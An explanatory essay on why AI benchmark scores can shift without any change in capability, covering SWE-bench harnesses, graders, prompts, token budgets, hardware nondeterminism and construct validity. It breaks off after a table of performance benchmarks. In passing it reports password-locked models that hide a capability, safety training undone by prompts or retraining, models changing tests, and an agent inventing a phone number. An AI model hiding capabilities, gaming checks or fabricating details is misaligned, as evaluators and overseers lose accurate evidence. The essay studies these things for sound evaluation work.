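# How AI benchmark scores can change without a change in capability

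## What a benchmark score is and what it is meant to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for running a model on them and grading the results. It produces a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved, which developers routinely publish when they release a model. Most readers take the score as a measure of capability, meaning what the model can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions rather than what it did on one test. That reading is often fair, but the score also depends on how the testers ran the model and graded its answers, and a change in either can change the score even if the model stays the same. Inferring greater capability from a higher score therefore relies on several assumptions, which usually go unstated.

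Benchmark scores influence purchases, research funding and safety decisions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that companies had come to use outside benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. Scores also affect research funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results in 1987 on a speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the revival. Developers also use scores to judge how dangerous a model is. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used a coding benchmark as one of several tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting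 autonomously, a level in its policy on catastrophic risks. For that purpose, a score that is too low is at least as worrying as one that is too high, because it can lead the developer to underestimate the risk.

### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the coding benchmark SWE-bench from real work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and at least one of the project's automatic tests failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 items, as the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark are called.

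One item comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that the function for laying out several plots side by side accepted `True` or `False` for the setting that makes them share an axis, but gave an error for `1` or `0`, which the user expected to work the same way. The report included a short piece of code that triggered the error. The item consists of the report and a copy of the whole matplotlib repository from just before a contributor fixed the problem.

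The choice of tasks in a benchmark affects the score. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released an approved subset of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. With the best available setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the subset. Some of the gain may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

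The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and a compute allowance, and collects its answers. The average repository in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, far more than a 2023 model could take in at once, so the harness had to select which files to include. For the matplotlib item, it supplied the files that the human fix had edited. It also gave the model instructions and an example of a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add, and allowed one attempt.

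Under those conditions Claude 2, an Anthropic model, solved 4.8% of all items. When a keyword search picked the files instead, the same model solved 1.96%. When the harness again supplied the right files but cut them down to the lines around the needed edit, the model solved 5.9%. All three are valid measurements of the same model. Jimenez and colleagues put 1.96% in their abstract, which is reasonable because an engineer facing a new bug does not know in advance which files to change.

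Later harnesses let the model work as an agent that searches the repository, runs code and revises its attempt. OpenAI reported that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 items, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness that only retrieved files and 28.3% with an agent harness called CodeR. The computer that runs the benchmark can also affect the score. On Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use could exceed a strict limit and end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

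For the matplotlib item, Claude 2 wrote a patch that changed two lines. The old code checked whether the setting was `True` or `False`, and the new code also accepted `1` and `0`. The human fix was tidier and treated any value that was not text as a yes or no. The answer format can alter the result here because many models of the time wrote malformed patches. With files from the keyword search, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code. Rewriting whole files was harder than writing patches, and Claude 2's score with the right files fell from 4.8% to 2.2% when the researchers asked for whole files.

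The patch then goes to the grader. A grader is whatever decides if an answer counts, which may be an answer key, a person or another model. In SWE-bench it is the project's own test suite, and the model is never shown the tests used for grading. A program restores the repository to its state before the human fix, installs the software, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to repair it and applies it again, which also changes scores.

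The tests fall into two groups. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model solved the reported problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The matplotlib item has one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests, and Claude 2's patch passed them all.

One failure shows why both groups of tests are included. A user of astropy, a library for astronomers, complained that a file reader accepted commands only in capital letters. Claude 2 rewrote the pattern in lowercase, which did not make the file reader case-insensitive. The patch failed both the new test and existing tests that had passed before.

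Tests can misjudge a patch too. When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it instructs the model not to change the tests, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, which is sound engineering, but then fail because the grader uses the original tests. Worse, some tests require details that the issue never mentioned. Faulty tests were one reason OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, as it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the suggested replacement, are broken.

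A scoring rule turns the graded answer into points. SWE-bench gives one point if every test in both groups passes and nothing otherwise. With the right files supplied, 110 of Claude 2's patches earned a point. Another 26 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, so a rule that counted only the fail-to-pass tests would have given 136 points. By contrast, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 coding tasks whose graders award partial credit against weighted criteria, though faults that would make a project's maintainer refuse the change disqualify the answer outright.

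Last, an aggregation rule combines the results on many items into one score or ranking. SWE-bench uses the percentage of items solved, so projects with more items count more. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 items and nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, so a model that is unusually good at Django will do well. If the benchmark averaged the results within each project and then across the twelve projects, the same passes and failures would give a different score and possibly a different ranking of models.

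The percentage then appears on a leaderboard, a public ranking, and how to interpret it depends on what is being ranked. The full SWE-bench leaderboard compares whole systems, each a model with whatever harness its makers prefer. A second list compares models run in the same minimal harness, which makes the comparison between models fairer. The maintainers caution that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable. Version 2 changed how the model issues commands, and it no longer fixes the setting that controls how random the model's output is.

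### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced much the same difficulty with tests of people, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their concepts. The simpler one is reliability, the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Jimenez and colleagues removed most of this variation by having each model always take its most probable next word, and they collected a single patch per item. Pigott instead ran seven models five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, but the gap was not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced it. A leaderboard with one run per model would have shown a similar gap without any sign that it could be due to chance.

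A reliable measure can still be a poor one. A bathroom scale that shows the same figure every time you step on it is very reliable, and if it is calibrated correctly, it is also a good measure of weight. But it is a poor measure of fitness, because a person who takes up weightlifting may get both fitter and heavier. Averaging ten readings would not help, because the error is not random.

The scale lacks construct validity when someone uses it to judge fitness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term. It describes a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test performance. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and often no other measure is good enough to check the test against.

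They gave a hypothetical example in which scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore has to check whether the scores agree with an established anxiety scale and with friends' reports of how tense the person is, and whether they are unrelated to career aims, which should correlate with ambition. Each result makes one interpretation of the test more credible and another less so, but no single correlation can establish what the test measures.

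The same reasoning applies to AI with little change. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them. They separate the phenomenon of interest from the task, the metric and the claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Just as a student can sweat without being anxious, a model can match the answers without reasoning in the intended way.

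The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A benchmark should therefore be judged valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation of its scores. A high score on SWE-bench Verified may be decent evidence that a system can fix small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can do a software engineer's job.

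Messick distinguished two ways in which such an interpretation can fail. One is construct under-representation, where the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the attribute. SWE-bench Verified can be criticised for this if the attribute is software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of its items are bug fixes and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. The items rarely require designing a system or working out what a vague request means. The tests also don't cover everything that matters in a bug fix. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review patches, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests.

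The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something besides the attribute causes differences in scores. It can lower a score, as when pupils who know history but read poorly get low marks on a history exam written in difficult prose. They would get the same low marks next week, so the exam is reliable but, for those pupils, invalid. The patch format caused a similar problem for models in 2023, if the aim was to measure how well they could repair code. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise a score, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Similarly, a model can score higher on SWE-bench because its training data included the human fix.

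People can disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of a broader ability that some schools aim to teach. The same disagreement can arise over the harness. A company that will use a model inside one particular harness wants the score of the two together, because the harness's contribution is part of what it is buying. A researcher who wants to know if this year's model is more capable than last year's has to hold the harness fixed, because otherwise any improvement in the harness will look like an improvement in the model.

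## When a capability counts as unchanged

Holding the harness fixed helps show whether a score changed because of the model, but not whether the model's capability changed. A model that has memorised the test answers will score higher in the same harness without being any better at the tasks. Saying that the capability stayed the same requires a criterion, and there are at least three.

The strictest criterion is that the model's weights are identical. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. If the score rises while the weights stay the same, the cause must be outside the model, for example in the harness, the grader or chance. This makes the criterion useful in experiments, but it is little help once the weights differ, because any further training changes them, even if it only makes the model more polite. Identical weights also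 don't guarantee identical results for users, as Claude 2's varying scores on SWE-bench showed.

A more informative criterion is performance on fresh items of the same kind as the benchmark's. A single fresh item is weak evidence because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, a model can fail it due to ambiguous wording or a fault in how the software reads the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead says that a model M has a capability if E[m(M; q, p)], its average result over many questions q and prompts p, stays well above a baseline and is stable under small changes of wording. The main difficulty is deciding which questions and prompts to include in the average.

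The criterion closest to what most people care about is performance on the real tasks that the benchmark represents. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable human intervention after forgetting where certain credentials were stored, and it made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A benchmark of isolated coding problems would not have revealed either lapse. But the experiment cost about $1,000 for a single task, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models cleanly because results can vary more between runs than between agents.

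They also point out that "what an agent can do" is ambiguous. It may mean what the agent achieves on a typical attempt, or what it achieves at its best, with plenty of resources and someone to help it past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Two models can be equal in one sense but not the other.

### What a failure shows

A low score does not always mean a model lacks the capability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies who drop their toys may seem to know nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that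 floated without support, apparently because they expected the objects to fall. On this account, a capability is unchanged as long as the competence is unchanged, even if the score changes.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, avoiding the word "knowledge". They describe an experiment in which researchers asked language models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on such questions than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. A model can therefore track grammar but fail to answer questions about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that these probabilities are the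 natural place to look for a language model's competence. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance is useful for AI.

The main objection is that a defender can blame any failure on the test, which makes claims about competence hard to refute. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes excusing a failure only if some other explanation is better than the absence of the capacity. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three chunks instead of individual letters, which is more a problem with its input than with its reasoning. Another safeguard is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases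 but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the competence was missing.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, makes the more radical objection that a prompt helps to create a language model's outputs rather than retrieving fixed answers already inside it. Johnson writes mainly about the values that models express, which can shift with small changes in wording. If the same is true of skills, there is no single underlying quantity for a benchmark to measure, and a capability can only be called unchanged over a stated range of prompts.

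### What a success shows

Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries. If he had already seen all the vases with their labels, his success would show only that he recognises them. They think that most people in the field implicitly say a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. By that definition, Kevin can detect forgeries even if he is only recognising vases he has seen before.

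Their alternative adds the condition that the model "tries" to do the task. A model can do a task if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They count an output as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task, without assuming that models have intentions, and they propose a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to say 57 whatever the question would fail the first check.

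To apply the definition, an evaluator tests the model on many questions under several sets of conditions and discards outputs that were not attempts to answer. If the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

The definition gives an awkward result for a model that never tries a task. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, in which case the definition would count it as capable, although most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and suggest also requiring that the model have some way of accomplishing the task that it is reasonably likely to take.

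The definition can also produce a perfect record from very little evidence. If a model attempts 5 questions out of 100 and answers all 5 correctly, the other 95 don't count. Harding and Sharadin recognise this and warn against claims about abilities that a model attempts to use only on a narrow range of questions.

### What the score supports on its own

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark result alone supports only a claim about performance on that dataset, and that any further claim needs assumptions. They write this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. Even the claim that a model would do equally well on new items from the same source needs three assumptions: the model is independent of the test data, the items are independent samples from a single source, and there are enough items. Claims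 about a broader task or about usefulness in practice need further assumptions.

Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest reported error on the image benchmark ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Other researchers later rebuilt the dataset using the original method, and models did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a higher ImageNet rank is fair evidence that a model is better at image classification in general, but that an ImageNet score is not a good estimate of the model's general error rate.

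Researchers don't have to rely on a single dataset to estimate a capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that many flawed benchmarks of mathematical reasoning can together give a good estimate of the underlying capability. Kearns fitted a statistical model to a large set of leaderboard results, used it to estimate a few capabilities, and predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method did. This is evidence against treating every score as only a fact about one dataset.

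But the estimates also depend on assumptions about how a model's size, capabilities and scores are related. When Kearns used a simpler statistical model, the main "capability" it produced appeared to be little more than a proxy for size. Researchers who combine benchmarks can therefore test some of the assumptions, but they still have to make them.

### Five hard cases

The three criteria agree in easy cases, such as when the model has not changed, but disagree in the five cases below. In the first four, we assume that the change raised the benchmark score.

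| Case | Same weights? | Better on fresh items? | Better on real tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | Yes | Yes, with the tools | Yes, if users get the tools |
| Ten times the thinking time | Yes | Yes, with the extra time | Yes, if users will wait and pay |
| Memorised answers | No | No | No, unless the same questions come up |
| Training only on the answer format | No | Yes, in that format | Only where the format matters |
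| Able to do the task but declines | Yes, if an instruction is the cause; no, if training is | No, worse | Worse, unless someone gets round the refusal |

Whether better tools change a model's capability depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat prompts, tools and content filters as background conditions, so on their view better tools don't change the model's capability. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of it, and they would say that especially complex software around a model creates a new model.

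The boundary matters most when a tool does part of the reasoning. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. In the resulting dispute, as Millière and Rathkopf recount it, one group took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If counting is part of reasoning by analogy, the tool supplies a skill that the model lacks, but if counting is incidental, the tool only removes an obstacle.

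A similar question is whether extra thinking time changes a model's capability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps the model preferred "jars", and after more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". They conclude that the model had the competence all along.

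*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead defines capability relative to a computing budget: a model has a capability only if it is likely enough to succeed within that budget. Under this definition, a model given ten times the budget could have more capability. Both definitions are workable, but a claim that a capability has or has not changed should include the budget, since an answer that takes ten times the computing power may not be worth its cost.

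Memorisation seems the clearest case. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a model that had stored a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. But Kevin could do a good job for an auctioneer who received only vases that Kevin had already seen. On the real-task criterion, his memory would count as an improvement, though a fragile one, because it would not help him with an unfamiliar vase.

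Training on the answer format exposes a weakness in the fresh-item criterion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, could track another person's mistaken belief. The model could not reply in the required format, but the probabilities it gave to the possible answers showed that it could track the belief. Teaching such a model the format would raise its score on the benchmark and on any fresh items in the same format. To find out whether anything else had improved, an evaluator would have to vary the format or compare the probabilities directly. Following a format can still be useful, for example when another program has to read the answers.

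A model's refusals can make its capability look smaller than it is. If a content filter blocked every harmful output, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model still had the harmful ability but that the model and filter together did not. They interpret safety training similarly, as mostly changing whether a model attempts a task. Their evidence is that clever prompts or a little further training can often bring back the harmful behaviour.

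Evaluators try to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. They may improve the prompt, add tools, allow more computing time or train the model further. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on models trained to reveal a capability only when given a password. Without the password, further training on the task recovered the capability best. Prompts with a few worked examples did fairly well, but directly altering the model's internal activity was ineffective.

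It can be hard to tell whether training has revealed an ability or taught one. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of training is enough, the model probably had the ability already. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that training a model to imitate people may not elicit its best performance if it would do better with strategies that no person uses. For such reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound and asks developers to publish the test conditions with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agent tasks in which the elicitation method mattered far more than the model version.

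None of the three criteria gives a sensible answer in all five cases, so the most workable definition combines parts of each. A model's capability is unchanged if, when it attempts the tasks, it does as well as before on fresh items across a stated range of formats, tools and budgets. By this standard, a new set of tools doesn't change the model's capability but may increase the whole system's. Anyone deciding whether to deploy or restrict the system also needs evidence from real tasks.

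### From a higher score to a higher capability

Suppose that model B scores higher than model A on a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula can then be filled in with seven premises:

1. The testers ran both models under the same conditions, and the gap is larger than chance would be likely to produce.
2. The scoring rule awards points in a way that suits the capability in question.
3. The aggregation rule combines the results in a way that suits it too.
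4. The tasks are sound and the grader judges the answers correctly.
5. Neither model met the test items or their answers during training.
6. Nobody optimised the score itself or selected a result for being high.
7. Both models attempted the tasks and actually did the ones they passed.

Therefore, B is more capable than A at tasks of this kind.

The conclusion is deliberately narrow. Extending it to a job or profession would also require showing that the benchmark's tasks represent that work well.

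"The same conditions" in the first premise can mean two things. The evaluation framework HELM gives every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin think this can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse, and they would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. Either policy is defensible if the testers apply it to both models, but the comparison isn't valid if they tune the prompts for B and leave A with the defaults.

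If any one of these premises is false, B's advantage can look larger or smaller than it is. Testing B under more generous conditions than A exaggerates the gain, and doing the reverse hides it. A scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success can hide steady progress, or make a slight improvement look like a big jump if it moves many answers just past the threshold for credit. An average can give too much weight to the tasks where B is strong or to those where it is weak. A grader may raise B's score by accepting wrong answers or lower it by rejecting correct but unusual solutions.

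The difference in score between an older model, A, and a newer model, B, may not match the difference in their capabilities. If B's training data contained the test, its score is too high, but if only A's did, the comparison understates B's progress. A developer may have tuned either model to the benchmark. B may also pass tasks by using a shortcut, or fail tasks it could do because it declines to attempt them.

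If a premise is false, the score is weaker evidence than it appeared, but B may still be better than A. Models with equal scores may also differ in capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate models of different capability. If A already solves nearly every item, B has almost no room to score higher, even if it is much more capable.

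## Prompts, software, compute and chance

Testing one model repeatedly without changing its weights provides the clearest evidence on the first premise, about test conditions and chance. Researchers who did this have measured score differences ranging from undetectable to more than 80 percentage points.

### Prompts and answer extraction

Prompt wording now has little effect on scores for some simple benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and Epoch AI found that popular testing libraries each use a different prompt for it. When Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, the average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch found that developers' own GPQA scores for top models did not differ significantly from its independent results.

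A prompt that confuses a model can ruin the test. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using 10 models. One benchmark, CyberMetric, had a literal placeholder in its instructions for formatting the answer. Two models produced mostly empty answers, one copied out the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four.

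Answer extraction is the step in which software identifies the answer a model gave. On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with one extraction method and 86.6% with another. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first method and 59.2% with the second, which put it 40 points ahead of Gemma-4 or 27 points behind, depending on the method.

The first method lets the model write a reply and searches it for an answer with a fixed text pattern. It measures whether the model can reach the right answer and state it in a form that the pattern matches. The second method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without a written reply, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. A model can't lose marks for formatting this way, but it also can't reason before it answers, which may be why Qwen3.6, a model that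 writes out its reasoning, did worse. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general. The written reply is closer to what a user sees, though a person would understand many replies that a text pattern misses.

Such large differences are unusual. The choice between these two methods changed the scores of eight of the 10 models, but the median difference among them was only 2.8 points.

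Scores also depend on how unreadable answers are counted. On one task in another benchmark, CTI-Bench, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's own code ignored the rest and reported 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with a standard set-up and used another model to interpret the replies, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, the only one of the three figures that is much use as a measure of its knowledge.

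### Harness and tools

Agents depend on their software more than models that only answer questions do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, ten times for each setting. At its recommended temperature, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the items in nano-agent, a minimal harness the researchers wrote, but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview was 32 points in nano-agent and half a point in R2E-Gym.

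Familiarity may explain part of this. *DCAS* (2026) observes that models trained in one harness do worse in others, even though the harnesses it studied all run the same loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It concludes that the models have the capability but don't know the other harnesses' conventions, especially for planning. As evidence, it reports that asking two models to write a plan first modestly improved their scores in two harnesses. The conclusion is plausible but too strong, because harnesses that share a loop can still differ in the quality of their tools.

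*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The results contradicted its preregistered prediction that stronger models would adapt better to an unfamiliar harness. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may be due to the tools rather than to how the harness organised the work.

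The effect also varies between models on safety tests. Across four harness configurations, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found an average range in safety scores of 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses across eight benchmarks, which found that the harness made scores harder to predict but the ranking of the systems remained stable.

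The service that connects the harness to the model can also affect the score. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that some of them returned errors or cut replies short. For gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock, the setting for how hard to reason did not reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

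### Tokens, time and attempts

Testers also limit how much a model can read and write before it has to stop, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than usual. The table shows the average gain in score compared with the typical published limit, using the upper figure where published limits vary.

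| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
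| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already generous. HealthBench is a clearer case of more tokens not helping, since its limit rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

A tight limit can hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores stopped improving fairly early as the limit rose, while the newer models' scores generally kept improving. A comparison at the usual limit would therefore have understated the newer models' advantage when given more time.

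Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each task. This raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam compared with counting only the first answer, with gains on the other three benchmarks in between. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not.

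In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This is reasonable for tasks such as breaking into a computer system, where an attacker can see which attempt worked, but it overstates performance when a user has to rely on a single answer.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated three scores from the same ten runs of DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. Its pass@1 score, the share of tasks solved on an average attempt, was 34.4%. Its pass@5 score, the expected share solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%. Its pass^5 score, the expected share solved in all five, was 15.5%. The last two scores are averages over all 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs. If the agent solved a task in five of the ten runs, only one choice contains no successes and only one contains five, so the task adds 251/252 to the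 pass@5 total but 1/252 to the pass^5 total. Because the same runs can produce such different scores, comparing one developer's pass@1 with another's pass@5 is meaningless.

### Hardware

Testers often set the temperature to 0 so that the model always chooses the most probable next token. This should produce the same output on every run, but *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the output still depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), how many GPUs share the work, and how many prompts they process together.

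Rounding can make a model give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and different set-ups add the same numbers in different orders. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the rest of the reply can differ greatly.

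Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in 12 hardware set-ups. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 points on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24, but only about 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. Switching from the usual 16-bit numbers to 32-bit numbers, which involve much less rounding, eliminated the variation on AIME'24. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) later fixed the order of the additions, which made most of the calculation give identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips.

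They also found that a change of date could look like a hardware effect. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This alone made outputs differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

Memory limits have a larger effect on agents, because an agent may install software and run programs while it works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's specifications strictly enforced.

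Raising the limits to three times the specification cut the share of runs that failed for infrastructure reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut such failures by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, so the test became easier as well as more reliable. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

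On SWE-bench, giving the model five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups.

### When the effect is smaller than the noise

Hardware matters most when a benchmark measures speed. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied three benchmarks that ask an agent to make a program faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, an earlier improvement to the program that serves as the standard for the agent's work. The researchers ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. No AI model was involved, so any failure came from the benchmark or the machines.

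| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Patch faster than the original in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
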